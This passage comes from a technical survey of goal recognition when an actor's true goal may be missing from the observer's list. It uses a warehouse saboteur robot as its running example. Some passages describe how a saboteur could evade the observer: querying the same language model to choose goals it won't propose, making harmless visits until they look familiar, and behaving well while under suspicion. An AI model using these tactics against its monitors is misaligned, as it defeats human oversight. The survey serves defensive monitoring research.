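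Thought-tracing mostly improved answers about what people believed, but not about their goals. In a test about a person searching a home for an object, it lowered accuracy on goal questions for all four language models, from 39.8 to 37.8 percent for GPT-4o and from 42.9 to 27.6 percent for Llama 3.3. Kim and colleagues found that the models often proposed that the person wanted an object they kept seeing. Someone who sees an object repeatedly and keeps searching probably wants something else. If a model with this bias proposed goals for a saboteur, it would suggest whatever the saboteur passed most often.

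*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the reasoning to explicit probability calculations. A language model proposes a few values for each mental variable, such as a belief or a goal, and estimates how strongly the variables affect one another. The program then calculates a posterior. If the answer is still uncertain, it adds another variable or an earlier observation and repeats the process. Across five benchmarks, this raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 63.39 to 80.93 percent. Models designed by hand for each benchmark reached 82.68 percent.

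The program decides whether a model is good enough by its utility:

U = −H − α|M|

Here H is the entropy of the answer, which is zero when one answer has probability 1, |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each variable. The utility is higher when the answer is more certain and the model has fewer variables, but it does not include how well the model fits the observations. In the warehouse, the closed-set posterior of 0.9999 for A has an entropy of about 0.001, so a program that used this utility would accept A without looking for D.

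*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a person's intention from video. One model proposes possible intentions, and another chooses from the best five. When the choosing model was given five answers that included the right one, it was correct on 85 percent of the test questions, compared with 78 percent for people. When the system had to produce its own candidates, its answers shared little wording with the correct ones, scoring 19.2 out of 100 for word overlap. An untrained model about half the size of the proposer scored 19.8 by answering directly. Word overlap is a crude measure, since "make tea" and "prepare a hot drink" share no words, but the untrained model also scored higher for similarity of meaning, 41.0 to 34.7. Rahimi and colleagues assume that the person in the video isn't deceptive.

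### Ranking a list is a different skill

The gap between those results shows why a good score at ranking listed goals is weak evidence that a system can propose new ones. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested only ranking. They gave language models a domain model, some observed actions and a finite list of goals that always contained the true one, and required the models to assign the goals scores that summed to one. They compared the models with Pereira and colleagues' landmark method, which counts how many of a goal's required steps have already occurred.

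| Recognizer | 10% of actions observed | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place. This inflates GPT-OSS's early accuracy because, given a tenth of the actions, it returned an average of 4.9 goals, while the landmark method returned 1.3.

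GPT-4o did no better with all the evidence than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models rely on prior expectations about what people want and make little use of the actor's behavior. GPT-5.4 did improve considerably, so this isn't a fixed limit on language models. But a system that uses one model both to suggest goals and to weigh them can apply the same expectations in both steps. The errors would at least be more independent if a language model suggested the goals and a planner weighed them, similar to how the Block Words algorithm separates the two steps.

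### When the proposer never suggests the true goal

A proposer learns from ordinary goals, or from text in which ordinary goals are far more common than sabotage. Suppose it suggests D on average once per thousand proposals and makes 20 proposals after each move. After ten moves, the chance that it has suggested D at least once is only 18 percent. A 95 percent chance would require about 3,000 proposals, or 150 moves.

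Evidence can overcome a goal's low prior, but it cannot help if the proposer never suggests the goal. The observer then has the same problem as with a closed list, except that nobody can inspect the list because it is implicit in the proposer.

A saboteur with access to the same language model can make the problem worse by describing its own behavior to the model, seeing which goals the model suggests, and choosing a goal or route that the model doesn't suggest.

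The observer can use the residual to decide when to look for new goals and where. Suppose a test has rejected A, B and C, and the moves that A fails to explain all go west. Instead of basing its proposals on what robots usually want, the observer could draw them evenly from, say, the 50 places northwest of the robot's starting point. Each proposal then has a 2 percent chance of being D. At 20 proposals per move, D has a 33 percent chance of being proposed after one move and an 87 percent chance within five. This only works if the goal is a place and the residual points toward it. If a saboteur wants to drain a battery, its moves may not point toward any particular place.

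### When the goals can explain anything

Letting the proposer generate a wider range of goals creates the opposite problem, because with enough goals to choose from, the observer will find one that fits whatever the robot does.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the observed behavior is the best possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that even a reward of zero everywhere qualifies, because no action is then better than any other. They therefore preferred rewards that make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives, and added a penalty for large rewards. These rules pick one reward out of many, but it may not be the actor's.

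A zero reward is less of a problem for recognizers that use β, because it predicts random moves and so fits a purposeful robot poorly. A goal written to match the observed moves, such as "make exactly these ten moves", is a bigger problem because it fits them perfectly. A goal with waypoints, such as "go to A by way of the loading dock and the charging station", can do the same less obviously, since any path is the shortest route through enough waypoints. Masters and Sardina's rationality measure, which falls when a robot wastes effort, would then be 1 for every robot in the warehouse.

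The residual is now zero, but the observer has learned nothing about where the robot is going. It has also lost the warning that an observer with a fixed list got from the five westward moves it couldn't explain.

### Charging for complexity

One remedy is to give more elaborate goals a lower prior. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten moves. If the observer creates a separate goal for each sequence and divides a total prior equal to A's evenly among them, each goal starts out about a million times less probable than A. The goal that matches the saboteur's record fits it perfectly, which raises its probability relative to A by a factor of 595,000, but this still leaves it less probable than A.

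D also needs a lower prior, because it is one of many places. Suppose the map has 1,000 places and each starts with a thousandth of A's prior. The table gives the odds against A when the saboteur goes north and west equally often.

| Moves observed | D against A | "Exactly these moves" against A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 |
| 20 | 338 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
| 30 | 196,000 to 1 | 0.18 to 1 |

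After ten moves, D and the goal tailored to those moves look equally good. But D's penalty is applied only once, while the tailored goal's penalty grows with every additional move because its description gets longer. The penalty also controls false alarms. If a robot really is heading for A, the chance that any of the 1,000 places ever leads A by 100 to 1 after the penalty is at most 1 percent. This follows from the same inequality that underlies always-valid tests.

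The penalty depends on the language the observer uses to describe goals. D gets a small penalty if "the northwest corner" is a basic term, but if the observer has to build D out of many smaller facts, a real goal may look contrived. Someone has to choose this language before seeing the behavior, and a saboteur's goal may be hard to express in it.

Preferring the simplest explanation also can't always identify an actor's goal, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behavior as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. A robot that wants to reach A and always chooses the best move behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid A and always chooses the worst. It also behaves like a robot that wants to make whatever moves it makes. The strange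 explanations are about as short as the sensible one and may be shorter, since a sensible account of a real actor has to include its mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the actor that it can't derive from the actor's behavior.

The argument matters less for guarding a warehouse than for deciding whether the robot meant to do harm. If two explanations predict the same moves in every situation, they also predict the same arrival at the fuse box, so the observer can protect it without choosing between them. However, a robot that wants to reach D may call for very different treatment from one that wants to reach A but has a planner that leads it to D.

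### Scoring goals on later actions

The other remedy is to count only the moves made after a goal is added to the list. *Hypothetical Minds* scores its hypotheses this way, using their predictions of behavior that hasn't happened yet.

The Block Words algorithm counts earlier actions when it weighs a new word. This is legitimate because the dictionary and the prior were fixed before the actor moved a block, so nobody could adjust them to fit the actions. A language model that reads the record of the robot's actions and then writes a goal in its own words can fit the goal to those actions, so only later actions should count as evidence for it.

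The observer also has to count the goals it has tried. If a robot is heading for A, any one new goal has at most a 1 percent chance of ever leading A by 100 to 1 on later moves. But if the observer proposes 50 goals, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, the observer could require a lead of 5,000 to 1. A saboteur that alternates between north and west gives D a lead of 100 to 1 in 8 moves and 5,000 to 1 in 14.

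Those extra moves may be enough for the saboteur to reach its goal. If D is ten squares north and ten west, and the observer thinks of it when the robot is halfway there, only ten moves remain. The lead from those moves is 581 to 1 when the robot arrives, short of the required 5,000 to 1. With the complexity penalty, the observer can use all 20 moves, but only if it set the penalty for each place in advance.

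The observer should keep the original warning even after it finds a goal that fits, whichever remedy it uses. If it adds D to its list and tests the robot again, the robot passes, because it behaves as a robot bound for D should. But D was not a goal the team expected. The observer should therefore also keep testing the robot against the original list, and use D to explain the warning.

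## How can a recognizer learn goals or action models it was never given?

Once the observer has put the northwest corner, D, on its list, it can predict the saboteur's route only if it knows what robots can do on the way there. It may have to learn both what robots can do and what their goals are. It can learn what actions do by watching honest robots, since they open the same gates and drain the same batteries as saboteurs, but it can't learn a saboteur's goals that way.

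### Domain models with marked gaps

*Landmark-Enhanced Heuristics for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses domain models in which a designer can mark the uncertain parts. An action can have possible preconditions and effects as well as known ones. For example, turning on a gas burner may or may not require pressing a spark button (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018, *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*). Each uncertain item is either real or not, so a model with K of them stands for 2ᴷ complete models, or 1,024 when K is 10. The actor plans with the one true model, but the observer doesn't know which it is.

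Planning with every possible model would take far too long, so the method relies on landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. It finds them by optimistically assuming that possible preconditions don't matter, possible helpful effects always occur, and no action undoes anything. These assumptions can make an impossible goal look possible, but they never rule out a possible one.

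Suppose a robot can deliver a crate to A only after loading the crate, opening the north gate and charging its battery. The model lists "crate loaded" as a known effect of loading, so it is a definite landmark. Only pressing a button could open the gate, and the model lists "gate open" as a possible effect of pressing it, so "gate open" is a possible landmark. The search for landmarks is fast but incomplete, and it misses "battery charged". When the observer sees the robot charging, it removes from the model every action that charges a battery and checks whether the robot could still reach A. The robot could not, so the observer adds "battery charged" to the landmarks as one the search overlooked.

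The simpler of the two scores for a goal G is the share of its landmarks that the robot has achieved:

h(G) = landmarks achieved / all landmarks found for G

The other score gives each landmark a weight of one divided by the number of candidate goals that share it. If B and C also require a loaded crate and a charged battery but each require a different gate, those two shared landmarks have a weight of 1/3 each and the north gate has a weight of 1. Once the robot has loaded the crate and charged its battery, the first score is 0.67 for every goal and the second is 0.4. Opening the north gate raises both of A's scores to 1 and leaves those of B and C unchanged.

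To test the method, Pereira and colleagues took complete models from 15 planning domains, marked 20 to 80 percent of the preconditions and effects as only possible, and added some false possibilities. The table gives the method's F1-score (also called the F-measure) when it uses the simpler score. The earlier landmark method ignores the uncertain parts of the model.

| Share of the model made uncertain | Earlier landmark method | All three kinds of landmark | Overlooked landmarks only |
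|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Using only overlooked landmarks works nearly as well as using all three kinds. The observer finds them by watching the actor, so they make up for gaps in the model only if the observer sees enough of the actions. Missing observations lowered scores more than missing knowledge of the domain did. With 20 percent of the model uncertain, the full method scored 0.76 when the observer saw half of the actions and 0.46 when it saw a tenth.

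The results behind these averages differ widely between domains. Pereira and Meneguzzi tested an earlier version of the method with half of the actions observed. For ferry problems, its answer included the true goal 99 percent of the time when a fifth of the model was uncertain and 93 percent when four-fifths was. For computer intrusion problems, the same increase in uncertainty cut the figure from 94 to 31 percent. When fewer of a model's effects are known, the method finds fewer landmarks, and many goals end up with nearly the same ones.

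Pereira and colleagues still make the closed-set assumption that the true goal is among the candidates, and they also require the model to contain every observed action. A designer can mark a known action as uncertain, but not one they never thought of, such as jamming a conveyor.

The optimistic assumptions also make a missing goal harder to notice, because an action the model doesn't clearly allow raises no suspicion, whether the robot is honest or a saboteur. The landmark scores have one advantage over posterior probabilities because they aren't scaled to sum to one. A robot that has achieved few landmarks for any listed goal after an hour of work therefore keeps its low scores. To use them as a warning, the observer would need to know how far along honest robots usually are by then.

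### Learning what actions do

A recognizer can also learn missing parts of an action model from observations. If actions have predictable effects, seeing one robot open a gate without a keycard is enough to show that the card isn't a precondition, but seeing a thousand robots open it while carrying cards doesn't show whether the card is needed. An observer therefore learns the most from varied behavior. Watching honest robots follow the same routine every day may not answer the questions that a saboteur's plan depends on, such as whether the gate opens without a card.

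Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, learned the whole transition function, the rule that gives the next state after each action, from past observations of continuous systems. Established recognizers using the learned rule instead of a hand-written one remained accurate compared with baseline methods. Errors in a learned model can also cause a residual even when the agent's goal is on the list. If the model underestimates how far robots slide on a wet floor, every robot that crosses it will seem to make a small detour.

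### When new goals arrive over time

Learning goals is harder because it requires a source of examples. *ODGR* (2024) introduced the problem of Online Dynamic Goal Recognition, and research on it assumes that somebody provides the examples. The recognizer first receives a domain, then a set of candidate goals, then behavior to explain. Later sets of goals replace earlier ones. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that recognizes which recipe a person is cooking and has to adjust when someone adds a recipe to the book.

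Dynamic goal recognition involves three kinds of work: learning the domain, adapting to new goals, and explaining observed behavior. Recognition by planning needs almost no training but calls a planner for every inference. Many newer recognizers train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each goal through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. They answer quickly but need new training for each new goal. GATLing, the first algorithm for the dynamic problem, combined existing policies. On flat maps without obstacles, it was accurate and much faster than earlier reinforcement learning methods.

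Shamir and Mirsky's method, GRAML, avoids training a policy for every new goal by learning to judge whether two paths lead to the same place. It first trains agents to reach a set of base goals and records their paths. It then shows pairs of paths to a neural network with two identical branches, each of which turns a path into a list of numbers, v. The similarity of two paths is:

similarity = exp(−Σ |v₁[i] − v₂[i]|)

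Training pushes the similarity between two paths toward 1 if they lead to the same goal and toward 0 if they lead to different goals. If the numbers representing two paths differ by a total of 0.1, their similarity is 0.90; if they differ by a total of 3, it is 0.05. Adding a goal requires only one example path to it. The recognizer compares the actor's path with the examples for all current goals and picks the goal whose example is most similar.

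The example can come from a person, a planner or a goal-conditioned policy, which is a single policy that takes a goal as an input and tries to reach it. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026) train such a policy on goals drawn from a whole region. Their method, GC-AURA, then checks how closely the actor's moves match what the policy would do for each candidate goal. For cases where the environment changes too, their Meta-AURA method trains a starting policy on many related environments so that it needs only a little extra training to adapt to a new one.

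The table compares these methods with DRACO, which trains a separate policy for every goal from scratch.

| Method | Trained in advance | Cost of new goals |
|---|---|---|
| GRAML with separate policies | Five policies of 300,000 steps each, plus the comparison network | One example path per goal: no computing if a person supplies it, about 75 seconds if a planner does |
| GRAML with a goal-conditioned policy | One policy of a million steps, plus the comparison network | 36 seconds for a set of goals in a parking task, 87 seconds for a robot arm |
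| GC-AURA | One policy, about 1,400 training rounds for a robot arm | No further training |
| Meta-AURA | A starting policy, 150 rounds for a grid and 50 for mazes | About 100 rounds per goal in the grid, 500 in a maze |
| DRACO | Nothing | About 350 to 1,000 rounds per goal; ten hours for five goals in the parking task |

### How accurate the fast methods are

Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML on about 200 problems in each of six environments. Given whole paths, it was correct 82 percent of the time in grid worlds, compared with 90 percent for a recognizer trained separately on each goal. In the parking task, it was correct 89 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a version of DRACO with a goal-conditioned policy. Accuracy was much lower early in the path, which is the part an observer has to rely on to stop a saboteur. After the first 30 percent of a path, GRAML was correct between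 35 and 51 percent of the time, depending on the environment, and the other methods did about as badly.

GRAML's accuracy also depends on the base goals, and Shamir and Mirsky caution that it may fail to recognize goals in parts of the goal space that training covered poorly. They found that accuracy dropped as the number of current goals grew. Both limitations matter for sabotage, because a saboteur's destination is likely to be somewhere robots rarely go, and an observer that tries to cover many such places will have a long list of current goals.

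In 20 tests with a robot arm, each with four possible goals, GC-AURA's policy recognized every goal after 600 rounds of training, although the observer saw only a tenth of each movement. Its full training took about as long as training DRACO for three or four goals, so it saves time when more goals than that will arrive. Meta-AURA's results come from ten problems per setting, so a score of 0.90 amounts to about one mistake, and small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better. With three goals in the grid and a tenth of the actions observed, Meta-AURA scored 0.90, the same as DRACO, which had over three times as much training per goal. In a maze where the observer saw only 1 percent of the path, Meta-AURA scored 0.90 and DRACO scored 0.40.

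GC-AURA did less well on a larger benchmark from *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025), which provides common test problems and software for these recognizers. It identified 98 percent of the arm's goals from whole movements, but only 22 percent of goals in a maze with four rooms, which is close to guessing when there are about five goals to choose from. Its accuracy in the maze was the same whether it saw the first 30 percent of a path or all of it. Insufficient training of the policy doesn't seem to explain this, because the version of GRAML that generates its examples with a goal-conditioned policy identified 97 percent of the goals in the same maze. A method that adds goals without extra work may therefore fail in one environment after succeeding in another, so a team would have to test it in its own warehouse.

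### Someone has to supply the new goals

In all of this work, a person or another program decides which goals are current, so the methods adapt quickly to a new goal but don't discover it themselves. The Gym benchmark's definition requires the recognizer to return a member of the latest set, so between updates the set is as closed as in any earlier method. If a manager opens a loading bay in the northeast and enters it in the system, GRAML can recognize robots going there after one example. If a saboteur heads for D before anyone has entered it, GRAML returns whichever listed goal has the most similar path.

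Goal-conditioned policies could still make discovery faster. An observer that samples 50 possible destinations from the northwest of the warehouse has to score each of them, and training 50 policies with DRACO would take days. A single goal-conditioned policy could score all 50 with no extra training, provided that it works in that environment. But a policy trained to reach locations couldn't score a goal like "drain the battery", because it only accepts locations as goals.

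GRAML's similarity scores could also warn the observer that the true goal isn't listed, because they aren't scaled to sum to one across the goals. If the actor's path has a similarity of only 0.05 to the nearest example, perhaps none of the listed goals is right. But the network is trained to separate the base goals from each other, which doesn't guarantee that it will place a path to an unfamiliar goal far from all the familiar ones. The observer would have to set a threshold using honest paths and then test it on held-out goals.

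*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) addresses a different weakness: most recognizers are designed for actors who take efficient routes. In its example, a person always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although another route is just as short. If this person sets off to the east, a recognizer that has learned the habit can infer that they are probably going to work. GRAIL therefore learns a separate policy for each listed goal by imitating recorded examples, including any habits they show. When actors followed such habits in a grid world, GRAIL recognized goals almost perfectly, while a method that assumed efficient behavior had F1-scores of 0.3 to 0.5.

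An observer that knows how honest robots usually behave will mistake less of that behavior for sabotage. But GRAIL needs demonstrations for every goal it can recognize, and the GRAIL paper describes its test environments as "closed-set". GRAIL improves the rows for A, B and C in the warehouse table but cannot produce one for D.

### Learning a missing feature from the residual

Two other methods start learning when something doesn't fit, without waiting to be told of a new goal. The first builds on Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, which learned less from a person's push when β was low. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot learns the missing feature instead.

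When β is low, the robot stops and asks the person for feature traces. To teach it to stay away from a laptop, for example, the person moves the arm from a position right above the laptop, where the feature is strong, to one far away, where it is weak. The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker all along the trace. It trains a neural network, φ, to reproduce this order for any two positions s and s′ on the trace:

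P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A trace of 20 positions gives 190 such comparisons, so ten traces give 1,900. The robot then adds the new feature to its model with a weight of zero and uses the person's correction to adjust the weights. In experiments with a robot arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less data than learning the whole reward from demonstrations, and the learned rewards worked better in new situations.

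The method depends on a person who knows what is missing and wants the robot to learn it. A saboteur won't provide feature traces. The observer could treat the saboteur's path as one, since the saboteur presumably gets closer to whatever it wants, but a single path fits too many features. A saboteur heading northwest gets closer to the fuse box, the west wall and the spare batteries, and farther from the supervisor's desk, and any of these distances could be the missing feature. The honest members of the team can still teach the observer what they want to protect. Someone could guide a robot away from the fuse box a few times to teach the observer about closeness to it, without knowing whether any saboteur is interested in fuses.

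### Storing a new opponent strategy

The second method learns from an opponent that isn't trying to teach anything. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, present BPR+, an algorithm for repeated games against an opponent that sometimes changes its strategy. The player keeps a library of known opponent strategies and a good response to each. It also stores how likely each reward is when it uses a given response against a given strategy. After using response π and receiving reward r, it updates its belief in each strategy τ:

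b′(τ) ∝ P(r | τ, π) b(τ)

On its own, this rule can only match the opponent to a known strategy, so BPR+ also tracks the unnormalized probability of recent rewards under each one. If the average falls below a threshold for every strategy in the library, BPR+ treats the opponent's strategy as new. It then explores actions to learn how the opponent responds, computes a good response to that behavior, and adds the new strategy and the computed response to the library. If the same strategy returns later, the player can recognize it without learning it again. In repeated games, BPR+ detected changes of strategy quickly and earned higher average rewards than the methods it was compared with.

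The observer can easily try the detection rule in the warehouse by using moves in place of rewards. In the long run, the moves of an honest robot heading for A have an average probability of 0.52 under A's row, and those of a saboteur that splits its moves between north and west average 0.40. With a threshold of 0.46, halfway between these averages, and a window of ten moves, the observer flags 62 percent of saboteurs but also 15 percent of honest robots. A longer window would separate the two better but delay detection.

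A recognizer that uses rewards to detect new behavior, as BPR+ does, wouldn't flag a robot that takes an unfamiliar route but delivers its loads on time. This reduces false warnings about harmless novelty, but the recognizer would also miss a saboteur that copied customer records while delivering its loads on time.

### What the observer can learn from a single act of sabotage

A player in a repeated game can lose some rounds while it studies a new strategy, but a saboteur may act only once. If the trip to D takes 20 moves, an observer that waits to see ten moves before it starts learning has already missed half the trip. The observer also can't explore freely, since trying out different responses might mean letting the robot into the fuse room to see what it does.

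Learning from an attack is therefore most useful against the next one. GRAML needs only one example, so the saboteur's recorded path to D would be enough to add D to the list. This helps if several saboteurs share a goal or one of them tries again. But if saboteurs are equally likely to attack any of 50 places, records of attacks on five places cover only a tenth of future attacks. Saboteurs who know about the earlier attacks can also choose a different target.

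The team can have its own members play the saboteur, so it doesn't need to wait for an attack to collect examples. It could also generate examples with a planner. At GRAML's 75 seconds of planning per goal, one path to each of 50 sensitive places would take about an hour. But Shamir and Mirsky tested sets of only three to nine goals, and accuracy was already falling as the sets grew. The generated paths would also show how a planner gets to the fuse box, whereas a real saboteur might take a slower route to avoid attention.

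Learning from unexplained behavior also lets a saboteur influence the observer. The saboteur could make harmless trips to D for several weeks until the observer stored them as a familiar pattern, then cut the power on a later trip that no longer looked unusual. BPR+ doesn't need to guard against this, because its library stores opponents' strategies and how to respond to them, whether or not those strategies are acceptable. An observer of a team would have to record separately whether anyone had authorized each goal it learned. Repeated visits to D would then help it predict a robot's next visit without leading it to treat that visit as permitted.

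## What should an observer do after a warning when it cannot name the goal?

When a test rejects every goal on the warehouse list, the observer has reason to worry but doesn't know where the robot is going. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test doesn't compare a goal with other explanations, so the observer can't tell from A's rejection whether the robot is heading for the unlisted corner D or somewhere else. If the robot is ten moves from doing harm, the observer may have to act before finding a better explanation.

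A decision of this kind normally depends on the expected harm:

Expected harm = Σ P(G | O) C(G)

Here C(G) is the cost to the team if the robot has goal G, and the sum runs over the candidate goals. An unlisted goal has no term in the sum, because the observer has given it neither a probability nor a cost.

### Ranking explanations by their cost

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka introduced utility-based plan recognition (UPR), the ranking by expected cost that their combined system applies after SBR, in *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (2007).

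In their airport example, a passenger is equally likely to be carrying an article or not. She stops and bends down. A passenger with an article puts it down at this point with probability 0.2, and one without an article picks one up with probability 0.3. The probabilities are therefore 0.10 for putting an article down and 0.15 for picking one up, which scale to 0.4 and 0.6. Putting an article down has a loss of 10 for the observer, since the passenger may leave it there, and picking one up has a loss of 0. The expected losses are 4 and 0, so putting an article down ranks first even though it is less likely.

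Picking something up has a cost of zero, so the system would rank putting something down first whenever its probability was above zero. The system therefore raises an alarm only when the highest expected cost reaches a threshold. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka tested a threshold on simulated drivers, adding a cost of 10 for each apparent lane change over 20 observations. With the threshold at 50, the system flagged all 100 drivers who zigzagged between lanes and raised no alarm for 99 percent of the safe drivers, even though a tenth of the observations put the car in the wrong lane.

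UPR helps with rare threats that are on the list. If the warehouse observer had listed a plan to cut the power, with a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 40 loads, UPR would have ranked it above a harmless trip to A because its expected loss is 2 loads. But UPR cannot rank a plan that isn't in its library. In the airport example, the scaling assumes that the passenger is either picking something up or putting something down, so it leaves out a passenger who is tying her shoe.

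A catch-all hypothesis gives unlisted goals a probability but doesn't specify how much harm they would do. Their average effect can be misleading. Suppose there are 20 helpful robots with unlisted goals for every saboteur, each helpful trip saves the team three loads, and each act of sabotage loses it 40. The average unlisted goal then saves the team about one load, which makes the warning look like good news. The observer should instead compare the results of its possible responses. For example, locking the fuse box may prevent a power cut without stopping anyone from fetching batteries.

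### Giving costs to places instead of goals

An observer may know what damage a robot could do at the fuse box without knowing whether any robot has it as a goal. The observer can therefore assign a level of harm to each state a robot might reach, whatever the robot's goal.

*Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) uses this approach to protect people from accidents. In one example, a walker crosses a grid that contains a hidden pit. Ramírez and Geffner's cost formula doesn't distinguish between the destination and the pit as the walker's goal, even when the walker falls in, because the route taken is a shortest one to both. Recognizing the true goal wouldn't have been enough to prevent the fall either, because the walker never wanted to reach the pit.

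Their method builds a graph of possible futures and treats all the actions available at each point as equally likely. It multiplies the probabilities along each path to the harmful state and averages the results to get a risk score. A trained classifier combines this score with other features, such as how far away the harmful state is, to decide whether to intervene. On their benchmarks, the classifiers outperformed three plan recognition methods. However, a second, equally likely path to the harmful state doubles the probability of reaching it but leaves the average unchanged. An observer that wants the total probability should add the path probabilities instead.

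Suppose the fuse box is at D, and the robot is one square south and one square east of it. The robot can reach the box in two moves, north and west in either order. If all directions are equally likely, the probability that it does so is 2 × 0.25², or 0.125. Multiplying this by a possible loss of 40 loads gives an exposure of 5 loads. A's move probabilities give 5.6 loads. But if the robot has already gone north five times and west five times, the learning catch-all gives a probability of 0.34 and an exposure of 13.7 loads. The unexplained moves have raised the estimate even though D isn't on the list of goals.

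This figure measures the opportunity to do harm. It assumes that any robot reaching the fuse box will cut the power, so it is too high for a robot fetching batteries. It also covers only the harmful states that someone has thought of, and Weerawardhana and colleagues assume that the observer knows both the harmful state and the one the user wants. Still, a team can often list its vulnerable equipment more completely than the reasons for tampering with it.

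### Acting to get better observations

An observer can also look for more evidence before it intervenes. In active goal recognition, the observer chooses its own actions to learn more about the actor's goal, for example by moving a camera.

Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in *Active Goal Recognition*, base their method on the landmarks that each goal requires. In their example, the police have a drone and want to know whether a fugitive is leaving the city by plane, train or bus. The algorithm works as follows:

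1. It finds the landmarks of each listed goal and selects those shared by the fewest goals. Passing the library, for instance, is a landmark only for the airport.
2. It asks a planner how the observer could check one of these landmarks, such as by flying the drone to the library.
3. It carries out the plan and passes the result to an ordinary goal recognizer, which updates the list of possible goals.

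In tests on 15 problems in each of seven domains, active observation helped the recognizer settle on the true goal earlier. The share of the actor's observations still to come at that point rose in every domain, by between 5.5 and 21.8 percentage points. For computer intrusions, it rose from 66.3 to 79.4 percent. These figures leave out the time an observer needs to plan and make its checks, and every actor in the tests followed an optimal plan.

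Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, consider an observer that often can't see the actor. It keeps a joint belief j(s, g) about the actor's position s and goal g. When the observer is in state u and receives observation o, it updates this belief by

j′(s, g) ∝ P(o | s, u) Σ P(s | s′, g) j(s′, g)

where the sum runs over the actor's possible previous positions s′. The observer can learn even from an empty camera view. If a robot bound for B should have passed the camera by now, not seeing it makes B less likely.

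The observer chooses its next action with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible future sequences of actions and observations and explores the promising ones further. The reward for a belief is the sum of the squared probabilities of the listed goals, so it rises as one goal becomes more certain. The table shows how often four methods gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the time the actor arrived. Each figure comes from 50 tasks with three listed goals.

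| How the observer moves | Learns from not seeing the actor | Small grid, actor nearby | Large grid, actor far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 24% | 12% |
| Searches for the actor, then follows it | No | 66% | 16% |
| Toward the actor's likeliest position | Yes | 82% | 60% |
| By tree search | Yes | 82% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues tested both ways of updating beliefs on the same observations, and the joint belief did better in every setting. Tree search was less reliable. In the large grid, it searched only about four steps ahead, which was often too few to predict a sighting of the actor. An observer that has lost track of a suspicious robot may do better by simply going where the robot probably is.

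### Would such a probe reveal an unlisted goal?

Both active methods assume that the true goal is on the list, and their experiments never leave it out. A probe that separates listed goals may therefore provide little information about a missing one.

Suppose the warehouse observer can install a sensor that detects either eastward or westward moves. The eastward sensor separates B from A and C, but the westward one can't separate any of the three, because a westward move has probability 0.1 under each. A planner that selects sensors to identify a listed goal would therefore choose the eastward one. But if a saboteur divides its moves evenly between north and west, the eastward sensor provides only 0.11 nats of evidence per move against all three listed goals, while the westward one provides 0.51.

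An observer that is sure of the wrong goal has even less reason to keep observing. Once it gives A a probability of 0.9999, the reward in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* is about 0.9998 out of a possible 1, so more observations seem to offer almost no gain.

Probes for listed goals can still show that the robot's goal is unlisted if their results rule out the whole list. If the robot has passed none of the places it must cross to reach A, B or C, an observer that keeps only goals consistent with the evidence will have none left.

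Adding the learning catch-all to the list makes the planner search for such evidence. After five moves north and five west, the catch-all predicts another westward move with probability 0.43, compared with 0.1 for the listed goals. The westward sensor therefore helps distinguish the listed goals from "something else", so the planner is more likely to choose it.

The observer can also provoke a response. Shvo and McIlraith give the example of putting an obstacle in the actor's path. Research on ad hoc teamwork, in which agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners, uses a similar idea. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes MeLIBA, a method that trains an agent to take actions that reveal its teammate's type. In the warehouse, the observer could order the robot to C. A bad wheel would keep pulling it west on the way south, while a saboteur might obey and return to D later. Provocation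 therefore works better for finding faults than for ruling out sabotage by a robot that knows it is under suspicion.

Probes can do harm. Shvo and McIlraith found that their unrestricted planner sometimes eliminated a goal by making it impossible to achieve. The available actions included stealing keys, shutting down servers and breaking vehicles. They prevented this by removing any observer action that would create or undo a landmark of a listed goal. But this rule doesn't protect a harmless unlisted goal. The observer could follow the rule and still block the way to the spare batteries at D.

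### Preparing for the worst

A maximin policy needs no probabilities. The observer works out the worst result of each possible response and chooses the response whose worst result is least bad.

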